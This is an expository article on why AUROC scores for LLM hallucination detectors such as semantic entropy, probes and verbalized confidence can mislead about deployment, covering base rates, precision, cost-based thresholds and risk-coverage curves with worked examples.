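# Why strong benchmark scores for hallucination detectors may not carry over to deployment

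## What hallucination detectors do and how they are usually scored

A large language model writes an answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. Likely text often differs from true text, so models produce fluent statements that are false or that are not supported by a document the model was given. Researchers call these statements hallucinations. A hallucination detector is any method that scores how likely an answer is to be a hallucination.

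A system uses the detector's score to decide what to do with an answer. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest arrangement, in which the system compares the score with a preset threshold and either shows the answer or replaces it with "I do not know". A less strict system might show the answer with a warning, run a search, or pass the case to a human reviewer.

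The word "hallucination" covers two different kinds of error. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) distinguish factuality hallucinations, which contradict real-world facts or make things up, from faithfulness hallucinations, which are inconsistent with the instructions, a supplied text or the answer's own reasoning. For example, a summary can be factually accurate but unfaithful to the article it summarises. Most of the research below concerns factual errors in answers to questions.

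### The main families of detector

The detectors that need the least computation use token probabilities, which the model has already computed while writing its answer. They add up the logarithms of these probabilities and treat an improbable answer as suspect. Because this would make long answers look suspect merely for their length, most versions divide the sum by the number of tokens. Perplexity, a common score of this kind, is the exponential of the average negative log-probability. Its weakness is that it depends on wording as well as content, because a model may put nearly all its probability on one claim but spread that probability over many ways of phrasing it.

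A second approach is to ask the same question several times, with random sampling, and check whether the answers agree. SelfCheckGPT compares the main answer with the extra samples, and one version uses a separate language model to judge whether the samples contradict that answer. Generating and comparing extra samples takes more computation. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) timed both approaches on a small Llama model in *OpenHalDet*, a benchmark that runs many detectors under one protocol. Perplexity took 4.5 seconds for a batch of up to 100 examples, while semantic entropy, an agreement method that needed five extra answers per question, took 444 seconds.

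A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations, using answers already marked right or wrong. An early example, SAPLMA, feeds the activations from one layer into a small neural network. A trained probe is fast, but training it requires labelled examples. Probes also need access to the model's internals, which rules out most models that companies offer only through an API. A variant called the semantic entropy probe learns to predict how much a model's sampled answers would disagree, so it doesn't need to sample answers when it is used.

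A detector can also prompt the model to assess an answer. In verbalized confidence, the prompt asks for a number, say from 0 to 100, for how sure the model is. In P(True), the prompt asks whether a proposed answer is true, and the detector reads the probability of the token "True".

These four families all draw on the model itself, and their outputs are called uncertainty scores. Detectors that check against a source document also need a text, such as an article, a retrieved web page or a patient record, and they estimate whether that text supports the answer. Similarity between the answer and the source is not enough to establish support. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of similarity on HaluEval, a benchmark of faithful and hallucinated responses. Similarity alone ranked the responses worse than chance, since both kinds use the source's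 vocabulary. Detectors of this family therefore tend to rely on a model trained to judge whether one passage implies another.

### Semantic entropy on one question

The best-known agreement method is semantic entropy. Most later work cites the version in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). One example in the paper is the question "What is the target of Sotorasib?" Sotorasib is a cancer drug that targets KRAS G12C, a mutant form of a protein. A model sometimes gives this answer and sometimes, under identical instructions, names another mutant, G12D.

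In an invented example, six of ten sampled answers give G12C in different wordings, three give G12D, and one gives EGFR, a different protein.

The detector first groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "G12C" and "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C" share a group. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-3.5 make these judgements for sentence-length answers. Here the result is three groups, with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The entropy of the shares is

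H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90.

H would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and ln 10, about 2.30, if each meant something different. Entropy computed over exact wordings would also be 2.30 for ten paraphrases of a single correct answer, which is why the answers are first grouped by meaning.

This is the discrete form of the method, which counts every sample equally. The standard form weights each sample by its token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two perform about equally well.

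The score describes the question more than any one answer. The system generates the answer it will show in a separate run, at a setting that favours the likeliest tokens, and the score is 0.90 whether that answer is G12C or G12D. A model that had learned the wrong fact and answered G12D ten times out of ten would get a score of 0. Farquhar and colleagues therefore limit their claim to what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. The method can also group answers incorrectly. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1 October 1998" in some samples and "1998" in others. The method put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

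### The standard evaluation, step by step

To test a detector, researchers need answers they know to be right or wrong. In most evaluations, they use the same method to get them, and the 2024 *Nature* paper is a good example.

Scoring usually starts with a set of short questions that have reference answers. TriviaQA is the usual choice. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, collected 95,000 question-answer pairs written by trivia enthusiasts, along with documents containing the evidence, to test reading comprehension. Natural Questions, which is also common, consists of real Google Search queries. Farquhar and colleagues used both and added SQuAD (questions on Wikipedia passages), BioASQ (life sciences) and SVAMP (elementary maths word problems), drawing 400 test questions at random from each. They withheld the accompanying passages because, they explain, recent models that could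 see them made too few mistakes on these datasets for a meaningful study.

Next, a model answers every question. The main *Nature* experiments used six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The prompt asked for a single brief sentence, and the answers averaged 96 characters.

Each answer then needs a correctness label, against which the detector will be scored. The older of the two common labelling methods measures how many words the answer shares with the reference and counts the answer as correct if the overlap is above some cut-off. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) lists the choices that earlier evaluations made. For ROUGE-L, a popular overlap measure, four of the listed papers set the cut-off at 0.5, while two others tried values from 0.1 to 1.0.

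The newer method uses an LLM judge, a language model that reads the question, the reference and the answer and returns a verdict. Farquhar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to answer yes or no on whether the proposed answer meant the same as the expected one, and checked a sample of its verdicts by hand. They used word overlap only for answers of a few words, because even a correct full sentence shares too small a fraction of its words with a one-word reference.

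Finally, the detector scores the same answers without seeing the labels, and the researchers measure how well its scores separate wrong answers from right ones, usually with AUROC.

### AUROC and the basic rates

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a higher detector score than a randomly chosen correct answer, with ties counted as half. Suppose a detector scores six answers. Three are hallucinations, with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three are correct, with scores of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. This gives nine pairs of a hallucination and a correct answer. The hallucination at 0.9 outscores all three correct answers, and the other two hallucinations each outscore all but the one at 0.7. Seven of the nine pairs are therefore in the right order, so the AUROC is about 0.78. A detector that scores at random gets about 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

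Only the order of the scores enters this count. Multiply all six by a hundred, or square them, and the AUROC stays at 0.78.

A working system, by contrast, has to act on each answer, and for that it needs a threshold, the score above which it flags an answer. Take 100 answers and one particular threshold, again with invented numbers:

| | Hallucinations | Correct answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
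| Flagged | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| Let through | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all answers that are hallucinations, here 40 of 100, or 40%. Recall is the share of hallucinations that the detector flags: 30 of 40, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of correct answers that it flags: 15 of 60, or 25%. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinations: 30 of 45, or 67%. Precision determines how often someone reviewing the flagged answers finds a real error.

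Lowering the threshold flags more answers of both kinds, so recall and the false positive rate rise together. Plotting one against the other for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve (AUROC) equals the fraction of correctly ordered pairs.

Verbalized confidence runs from 0 to 100 and perplexity from 1 with no upper limit, so no single threshold would suit both. Kang and colleagues say this is why the literature generally prefers metrics that need no threshold, since researchers can then compare detectors without choosing a separate, debatable threshold for each.

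### The 2024 results and current practice

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of five datasets and six models. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without the grouping by meaning, 0.698 for P(True), and 0.687 for a probe on the model's final hidden state. This means that semantic entropy ranked a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one about 79 times in 100, and the other methods did so about 70 times. They regard 0.790 as a lower bound on how well the method finds confabulations, because the evaluation also includes consistent errors, which it was never designed to catch. That is fair as a claim about the method, but 0.790 is still the relevant figure for a user who wants to know whether an answer is wrong for any reason. The paper also reports how accurate the remaining answers become as the system refuses to give more of the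 doubtful ones, but later papers mostly adopted AUROC.

AUROC is still the main metric. In June 2026, Li and colleagues made it the primary metric of OpenHalDet, a benchmark that covers 16 detectors and 17 datasets. It goes well beyond trivia to include summaries, retrieved documents, mathematics, code and tool calls. GPT-4o-mini labels each answer as correct, a hallucination or an abstention, and the evaluation drops the abstentions. Other 2026 papers also use AUROC. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) evaluates a probe-based detector and reports an AUROC of 98.4% on HaluEval with Mistral-7B. Some papers, including *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026), also report a measure closer to practical use, the precision at a threshold that catches 90% of hallucinations.

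OpenHalDet's results show how much a detector's AUROC depends on the task. With Llama-3.1-8B as the answering model, SAPLMA scored 91.7% on TriviaQA but 66.6% on XSum, a news summarisation dataset. Semantic entropy fell from 70.9% to 52.1%, barely better than chance. No family of detectors was best in every setting. The top scores were higher with access to the model's internals, but that access did not guarantee a good score.

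A detector's score can vary even on the same task. On TriviaQA, with a Llama 3.1 model of the same size, *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) reports an AUROC of 85.1% for semantic entropy, fourteen points above the OpenHalDet figure. The method doesn't fix the prompt, the number of samples (OpenHalDet uses five, the *Nature* paper ten, Xia and colleagues twenty), the model that groups the samples, or the judge, and any of these might account for the gap.

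AUROC also depends on whether a high or a low score is taken as a sign of hallucination. Li and colleagues decide this on the test set itself, which would explain why no AUROC in their main results falls below 50%. *MultiHaluDet*, in contrast, lists token-probability and self-rating baselines at 41.1% to 49.7%. A researcher with labels can reverse the direction afterwards, which would turn 41.1% into 58.9%, but someone running a live system has to know the direction in advance.

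### What the procedure assumes

Using an AUROC from this procedure to predict how useful a detector will be in a working system requires several assumptions. The first is that the labels are correct. Santilli and colleagues point out that the calculation uses labels from an overlap measure or a judge in place of the truth, so the result is only an estimate of the true AUROC. The quality of the judge also varies. Xia and colleagues, for example, had the model under test grade its own answers.

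The usual scoring also assumes that test questions resemble those the system will receive in deployment. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) observes that researchers typically test detectors on isolated short questions with simple prompts, whereas real users make typing errors, refer back to earlier turns and want answers that contain many claims. Changing the question set can change how detectors rank. Xia and colleagues found that methods based on agreement in meaning did best on TriviaQA but poorly on SimpleQA, a harder set of factual questions, where asking the model to rate itself did best.

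AUROC compares one hallucination with one correct answer at a time, so it does not depend on whether hallucinations make up half of all answers or one in a hundred. In the experiments, the researchers' choices partly determine that share. Withholding the passages raises it, and leaving out abstentions changes it again.

The usual scoring procedure never sets a threshold. According to Bakman and colleagues, a developer has to collect a calibration set of labelled answers, find a threshold that gives the desired recall on it, and then rely on that threshold to give roughly the same recall on unlabelled answers.

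## What AUROC leaves out: error rates, thresholds and the cost of false alarms

AUROC alone doesn't determine a detector's precision, which also depends on the threshold and on the share of answers that are wrong. The same detector, with the same AUROC and threshold, can have a precision of 88% in one system and 7% in another if the systems' error rates differ enough.

### From error rates to precision

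Write b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate. Among N answers there are bN hallucinations, and the detector flags rbN of them. There are also (1 − b)N correct answers, and it flags f(1 − b)N of those. Precision is the first group of flags divided by both groups together, and N cancels:

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

For the earlier table of 100 answers this gives 67% again. A rearranged version is easier to reason with. Among flagged answers, the number of real errors per false alarm is

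(b / (1 − b)) × (r / f).

The first factor describes the traffic, and the second describes the detector at its threshold.

Suppose a detector's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with mean 0 for correct answers and mean d for hallucinations. AUROC is the probability that a random hallucination scores higher than a random correct answer. The difference between their scores is normal with mean d and standard deviation √2, so AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. An AUROC of 0.90 therefore requires d ≈ 1.81. A threshold of 1.28 flags 10% of correct answers. It is 0.53 below the mean score for hallucinations, so it flags Φ(0.53), or about 70%, of them.

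Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to spot fabricated names, dates and citations in long answers. Their strongest version, the LoRA probe, also trains small additions to the model's weights. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the LoRA probe had an AUROC of 0.905 and caught 72% of fabricated entities at a 10% false positive rate. On a smaller Llama model, the figures were 0.894 and 68%.

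With recall at 70% and the false positive rate at 10%, the invented detector does the following to 10,000 answers:

| Base rate | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,511 | 1,489 | 500 | 88% |
| 5% | 351 | 149 | 950 | 27% |
| 1% | 70 | 30 | 990 | 7% |

In the 5% row, a reviewer receives 1,301 flagged answers, of which only about 27% contain errors. At three minutes each, checking them takes 65 hours, or about 11 minutes per error found. In the 1% row, it takes about 45 minutes per error. The detector still helps, because at the 5% rate a reviewer would have to read about 20 randomly chosen answers to find one error, compared with fewer than four flagged ones. But 27% is much lower than most people would guess from an AUROC of 0.90.

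A test set full of errors can also make a poor detector look good. At a 90% base rate, the example detector has a precision of 98%. If its false positive rate were 40% instead of 10%, precision would fall only to 94%. At a 5% base rate, the same change takes precision from 27% to 8%. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), a paper on datasets that researchers build by running a detector, explains that when nearly everything in the validation set is a true case, precision is near 1 whatever the false positive rate, so the validation is "close to no evidence" about how the detector will perform where true cases are rare.

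### Base rates in benchmarks and in use

Wrong answers are common in hallucination benchmarks, partly by design. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared detectors on six datasets. In each, the rarer class, whether correct or hallucinated answers, made up between 31% and 50% of the examples, so at least 31% were hallucinations. In *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about medical images, the hallucination rate ranged from 44% to 77% depending on the model.

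Companies seldom publish the corresponding rate for their live systems. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives one of the few usable figures, based on ChatGPT production traffic with web browsing switched on. OpenAI found at least one major incorrect claim in 4.8% of responses from gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of the model, and in 11.6% from the faster gpt-5-main. The share was 22.0% for o3 and 20.6% for GPT-4o, both older models. The 5% row of the table is therefore realistic for a good model in 2025, though the rate would be higher if minor errors were counted.

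Newer estimates of the base rate are harder to use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests factual accuracy on conversations that users had flagged for errors, and warns that the resulting error rates should be much higher than those in production. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) comes closer to ordinary traffic. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and labelled the results automatically. It describes the rate of fabricated facts as very low, but adds that the judge model for this category has lower precision. A judge's false alarms can inflate the measured base rate. If 1% of answers are wrong, and a judge flags 90% of those but also 2% of the correct ones, the measured error rate will be 2.9%.

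Low base rates sharply reduce the precision of tools that check references. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested language models as checkers of bibliography entries, on a benchmark where more than half the entries were hallucinated. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 90.6% of the bad entries and wrongly flagged 15.4% of the good ones. At those rates, its precision would be 71.6% if 30% of entries were bad, 10.7% if 2% were, and 2.9% if 0.5% were. On the benchmark, GPT-5.1 had a higher F1, a score that combines precision and recall, than Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.77 against 0.63). But at a 2% base rate, GPT-5.1's precision would be 4.0% and Gemini's would be 16.3%, because GPT-5.1 flags 41% of good entries and Gemini flags only 5%. However, Gemini misses more than half of the bad entries.

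Kim and colleagues treat 2% as a realistic share of bad references for a conference, but the true share may be lower. The company GPTZero found fabricated citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. That is 1.1% of papers, and because a paper lists many references, the share of bad references must be even lower, unless GPTZero missed a great many or rejected submissions were much worse.

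Detectors for AI-generated images have the same problem. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) calculates that at a 1% base rate, one detector on its own would have a precision of 57%, while an ensemble of several would have a precision of only 13%, because the ensemble's false positive rate is 9.4 times as high. For practical use, this reverses the paper's headline comparison.

### The thresholds that AUROC averages over

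AUROC averages recall equally over all false positive rates from 0 to 1, but most of that range is useless to a deployer. In the worked example, thresholds that flag at least half of all correct answers contribute just under 0.50 of the 0.90 AUROC. At a 5% base rate, even the strictest of these thresholds would produce 4,750 false alarms to catch 482 errors. Thresholds with a false positive rate of 10% or less contribute only about 0.05.

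Two detectors can have the same AUROC but suit different jobs. Suppose they rank six answers, three hallucinations (H) and three correct (C), from most to least suspect. Detector A puts them in the order C H H H C C, and detector B in the order H H C C C H. Each ranks the hallucination above the correct answer in six of the nine possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.67. A reviewer with time to check only the top two answers finds one hallucination with A and two with B. To catch all three, however, A has to flag four answers and B all six.

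Obeso and colleagues found differences of this kind when they reported recall at a 10% false positive rate alongside AUROC. On long answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, token entropy (how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are) and semantic entropy had almost equal AUROCs, 0.712 and 0.714. But at that false positive rate, token entropy caught 30% of fabricated entities and semantic entropy caught 39%. If 5% of 10,000 items were errors, token entropy would catch 151 of them and semantic entropy 196, each with 950 false alarms.

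Detectors can also rank differently on AUROC and recall. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the LoRA probe had a higher AUROC than a plain linear probe, 0.875 to 0.864, but caught fewer wrong answers at the 10% false-alarm rate, 65% to 69%. AUROC is an even weaker guide to recall across different models and tasks. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.714 for the smaller Llama model on MATH, the same as semantic entropy in the long-answer test, but its recall was only 16%.

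These gaps are mostly modest, and a higher AUROC usually went with higher recall at the 10% rate. AUROC is a fair first guide to which detector is stronger, but it is much less useful for predicting how many errors a detector will catch at a tolerable number of false alarms.

### Precision-recall curves and recall at a fixed false positive rate

A common proposal is to plot precision against recall at every threshold and report the area under that curve (AUPRC or PR-AUC). *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation of hallucination detectors, reports AUPRC beside AUROC and calls it particularly valuable when correct answers outnumber hallucinations. The measure is appealing because precision, the share of flagged answers that are hallucinations, is what the reviewer sees.

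McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the idea that imbalance is a reason to prefer it. They begin by rewriting the two areas in a common form. Let t be the score of a randomly chosen hallucination, f(t) the false positive rate with the threshold at t, and q(t) the share of all answers that score above t. Then

AUROC = 1 − E[f(t)]

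AUPRC = 1 − (1 − b) E[f(t) / q(t)],

where E is the average over hallucinations. Apart from the factor 1 − b, which is fixed for a given dataset, the only difference is the division by q(t). Few answers score above a high threshold, so q(t) is small there and false positives weigh heavily.

McDermott and colleagues then consider a detector that ranks a hallucination just below a correct answer. Swapping the two raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises AUPRC more when the swap is near the top. In the six-answer example, average precision (a standard estimate of AUPRC) is 0.64 for A and 0.83 for B. B's is higher because its mistakes are all low in the ranking.

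McDermott and colleagues argue that the choice between AUROC and AUPRC should depend on what the detector is for. If false alarms are harmful and reviewers see only the highest-scoring outputs, AUPRC is appropriate because it gives extra weight to mistakes among high scores. If missing a hallucination is very harmful, AUPRC is a poor fit because it gives the least weight to hallucinations with low scores, however rare hallucinations are. When the detector has no particular intended use, they see no reason to favour one mistake over another, which supports using AUROC.

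They also simulated two groups, one with 5% positive cases and the other with 1%, and found that choosing improvements by AUPRC mainly helped the first group. In the more realistic of two procedures, the second group's AUROC fell. Results on real datasets were mixed when the groups' rates were close and clearer when they were far apart. A chatbot that is often wrong about law but rarely wrong about cooking would be a comparable case.

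Their argument seems right about comparing detectors, but the arithmetic of precision at a chosen threshold is the same whether one prefers AUROC or AUPRC. AUPRC also depends on the benchmark's base rate, which is a drawback when judging how a detector will do outside the benchmark. A detector that scores at random gets an AUPRC roughly equal to the base rate. In the endoscopy benchmark, RadFlag had a worse-than-chance AUROC of 0.37 on one model's answers but an AUPRC of 0.73. Hallucinations made up 76.5% of those answers, so random scoring would have given an AUPRC of about 0.77. On another model's answers, 44.1% of which were hallucinations, RadFlag's AUROC was higher, at 0.45, but its AUPRC was lower, at 0.39.

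Recall at a fixed false positive rate avoids this. It does not depend on the base rate, and it measures performance at a threshold that someone might use. The fixed rate has to be low enough for the base rate of hallucinations, though, and 10% often isn't. For half the flags to be real errors, recall divided by the false positive rate must equal the number of correct answers per hallucination, which is 19 at a 5% base rate and 99 at 1%. The example detector reaches a ratio of 19 at a false positive rate of about 2%, where it catches 40% of hallucinations. It reaches 99 only at about 0.1%, where it catches 10%.

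Rates that low are hard to measure on the usual test sets. The HaluEval sample that Hussain and Kantarcioglu used has 250 correct answers, so a 1% false positive rate amounts to two or three of them, and a couple of odd or mislabelled answers could move the threshold a long way. The unit also matters, because Obeso and colleagues count false positives per entity, and a long answer may contain dozens. If an answer had 20 correct entities and each had an independent 10% chance of a false flag, 88% of such answers would receive at least one. Obeso and colleagues consider about 70% recall at a 10% false positive rate insufficient for production use.

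### Choosing a threshold by cost

A deployer who can put rough numbers on the two kinds of mistake can derive the threshold from them. Let F be the cost of flagging a correct answer and M the cost of letting a hallucination through, with no cost for a right decision. Suppose an answer has probability p of being a hallucination. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and letting it through has an expected cost of pM. Flagging is cheaper when (1 − p)F < pM, that is, when

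p > F / (F + M).

If a missed error is as bad as a false alarm, the system should flag only answers that are more likely wrong than right. If a missed error is 19 times as bad, the system should flag any answer with more than a 5% chance of being wrong.

The p in this rule is the probability that an individual answer is a hallucination, and the best threshold depends on p for an answer that scores exactly at the threshold. In the worked example, the hallucination curve is about twice as high as the correct-answer curve at that score (a ratio of 1.97). At a 5% base rate this gives p ≈ 9%, well below the 27% average over all flagged answers, so the threshold is the best choice if a miss is about 10 times as bad as a false alarm. At a 50% base rate the same threshold would be best if a false alarm were twice as bad as a miss, and at 1% if a miss were 50 times as bad as a false alarm. A developer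 who copies a threshold from a balanced benchmark into live traffic therefore unintentionally changes how bad a miss is assumed to be relative to a false alarm.

A detector with a badly chosen threshold can be worse than no detector. Take the 10,000 answers at a 5% base rate again, and suppose a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. With no detector, all 500 hallucinations are missed. With the detector, there are 149 misses and 950 false alarms, or 1,099 mistakes in total. The best threshold for this weighting is much stricter. At that threshold the detector, which has an AUROC of 0.90, catches 118 hallucinations and raises 54 false alarms. That leaves 436 mistakes, about 13% fewer than with no detector.

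The original threshold is better than flagging nothing when a miss is more than 2.7 times as harmful as a false alarm, since it produces 950 false alarms for 351 catches. When a miss is more than about 57 times as harmful, flagging everything is better. Many uses in medicine or law probably fall inside that range or above it, so a precision of 27% may be acceptable there. Kim and colleagues likewise accept that a venue with enough reviewers, or a strong aversion to misses, might reasonably rank its checkers by recall.

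Applying the rule requires probabilities, and most detectors don't produce them. A semantic entropy of 0.90, for example, does not mean a 90% chance of error. Someone has to use labelled answers to estimate how often answers with a given score are wrong, and that relation changes with the base rate. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't show whether they can serve as probabilities. A detector with a low false positive rate can also give unreliable probabilities. Of the language models that Kim and colleagues ranked, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the fewest false positives, but its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, which flagged three times as many good entries, the gap was 4 points.

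### Why researchers still compare detectors by AUROC

AUROC does not depend on the base rate of hallucinations, which makes it a poor guide to precision but is also the best reason for using it. Hussain and Kantarcioglu chose it as their main metric because their six datasets differ in the share of hallucinations. If they had compared precision, a detector would have looked better on one dataset than another merely because that dataset contained more hallucinations. A researcher comparing methods also cannot know the traffic of every system that might adopt them, or how much harm errors would do there.

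The rearranged precision formula supports this up to a point. The base rate enters only through b / (1 − b), which is the same for every detector on the same traffic, so at given thresholds the detector with the higher r/f has the higher precision at any base rate. Kim and colleagues found that four checkers ranked in the same order by precision at every base rate from 0.5% to 30%. But r and f are as independent of the base rate as AUROC is. If a paper reported a few pairs of r and f at low false positive rates, readers could still compare detectors and could also calculate precision for their own traffic.

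The true AUROC does not change with the base rate, but estimates of it get noisier as hallucinations become scarce. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detectors on small models in three domains whose base rates differed 37-fold, with hallucinations making up 93% of answers to science questions. One detector's AUROC of 0.932 on commonsense questions was based on only five hallucinations. If one of the five had dropped from the top of the ranking to the middle, the AUROC would have fallen by about 0.1. In 18 of the 72 combinations of detector, model and domain, AUROC could not be calculated because either all or none of the answers were hallucinations.

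All the calculations above take recall and the false positive rate from one set of answers and apply them to another. This is valid if the new hallucinations and the new correct answers each score like the old ones, and only their proportions differ. In practice, the base rate tends to change because the questions or the model have changed, and the scores may change too. For example, GPT-5.1's false positive rate as a reference checker rose from 41% to 76% when Kim and colleagues gave it more recent papers. After such a shift, a threshold can fail even if the detector still ranks answers as well as before, and the ranking may also get worse. Without labelled answers from their own system, deployers can't calculate whether a benchmark AUROC of 0.90 would still be 0.90 on that system's questions.

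## Risk-coverage curves and the single numbers drawn from them

At a 5% base rate, only 27% of the example detector's flags were real errors. It left 8,699 of 10,000 answers unflagged, and 149 of those were wrong, so withholding the flagged answers lowers the error rate users see from 5% to 1.7%. Withholding 1,301 answers at random would have left the rate at 5%, with about 435 errors among the answers shown. The detector's low precision doesn't make it useless, but it does mean that the system withholds nearly three good answers for each bad one, which may be too many.

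Researchers call this arrangement selective prediction: the system answers when the detector's score is low, and otherwise abstains or refers the question to a person. Coverage is the share of answers that the system lets through, here 87%. Selective risk is the error rate among those answers, here 1.7%. With b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate,

coverage = 1 − rb − f(1 − b)

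selective risk = (1 − r)b / coverage.

The base rate affects coverage and selective risk, as it does precision. At the same recall and false positive rate, lowering the base rate from 50% to 1% raises coverage from 60% to 89% and reduces selective risk from 25% to 0.3%.

### A curve built from ten answers

Suppose a detector ranks ten answers from least to most suspect, and the third, eighth and tenth are wrong. The system could show only the first answer, or the first two, and so on up to all ten.

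| Answers shown | Last one added | Errors shown | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0 | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | right | 0 | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | wrong | 1 | 30% | 33% |
| 4 | right | 1 | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | right | 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | right | 1 | 60% | 17% |
| 7 | right | 1 | 70% | 14% |
| 8 | wrong | 2 | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | right | 2 | 90% | 22% |
| 10 | wrong | 3 | 100% | 30% |

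The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. At full coverage the system withholds nothing, so the risk equals the model's overall error rate, whatever the detector. If that rate is 30%, a random ranking would give a flat line at 30% on average. A perfect ranking would keep the risk at zero up to 70% coverage, after which it would climb to 30%. Real curves tend to be jagged at low coverage, where a single error among three answers gives a risk of 33%.

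### Reading the curve at one point

If a deployer knows how many cases the reviewers can handle, they can fix the coverage and read the risk from the curve. In the example, the risk at 80% coverage is 25%. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a paper on scientific reasoning, reports risk at 80% and 90% coverage.

A deployer with a limit on the error rate can instead look for the largest coverage within that limit. In the example, a limit of 15% allows a coverage of 70%, but a limit of 10% allows only 20%, because the third most confident answer is wrong. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses coverage at a target risk to evaluate systems that identify molecules from mass spectra. Its procedure for setting the threshold takes a confidence parameter as well as the target, because a threshold can meet the target on a small sample by luck.

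Both measures depend on the chosen point and on the model's accuracy. If every answer is either right or wrong, the base rate of wrong answers is one minus the accuracy, so a metric that depends on accuracy also depends on the base rate.

The model's accuracy also limits what any detector can achieve. If a model is right on 70% of questions and the system answers 80% of them, at least 10% of all questions must get a wrong answer, which is a selective risk of at least 12.5%. In general, the accuracy among the answers shown cannot exceed the model's overall accuracy divided by the coverage. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) applies this limit to language models that diagnose very rare diseases. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model ranked its own answers with an AUROC of 0.90, but its first diagnosis was right in only 4.3% of cases. Even a perfect ranking could not have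 raised accuracy above 43% in the top-ranked 10% of cases.

The same model's stated confidence could not be used to select a tenth of the cases, because it took so few distinct values that the cutoff fell inside a block of 140 cases with the same score. Semantic entropy has this problem too, because it is exactly zero whenever all the sampled answers agree. No threshold can separate the zero-entropy answers from one another, so their error rate limits how low the selective risk can reliably go.

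*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When Qwen3 4B answered TriviaQA questions, the many answers with zero entropy included both correct answers and hallucinations. With Ministral 8B on the biomedical questions of BioASQ, no threshold on the entropy-based scores brought the risk below 15% at a useful coverage, even though semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.811. When Phillips and colleagues set semantic entropy's threshold on calibration data for target risks between 5% and 30%, the error rate on test questions missed the target by 7 percentage points on average. Adding the score of a probe, which can tell zero-entropy answers apart, allowed lower risks. The problem varies by model, though, and semantic entropy reached the low-risk region by itself with Llama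 3.2 3B on TriviaQA.

### Averaging over the whole curve

A single point on the curve can make a detector look better than it is, so researchers often summarise the curve by its area. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all coverages, and lower is better. For the ten answers, it is 0.187, the mean of the last column in the table. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes AURC as a popular summary. AURC requires no threshold, but it depends on the model's accuracy as well as on the detector.

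That dependence is an advantage for some purposes. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) recommended AURC over AUROC for comparing systems built on different models. It also pointed out that an ROC curve doesn't show coverage, which determines running costs when every rejected case is expensive to handle.

Excess AURC subtracts the AURC of a perfect ranking, in an attempt to isolate the detector's contribution. A perfect ranking of the ten answers has an AURC of 0.065, which leaves an excess of 0.122. However, excess AURC still depends on the model's accuracy. In a large sample, a detector that scores at random has an excess AURC of 0.049 if the model is wrong 5% of the time and 0.347 if it is wrong half the time.

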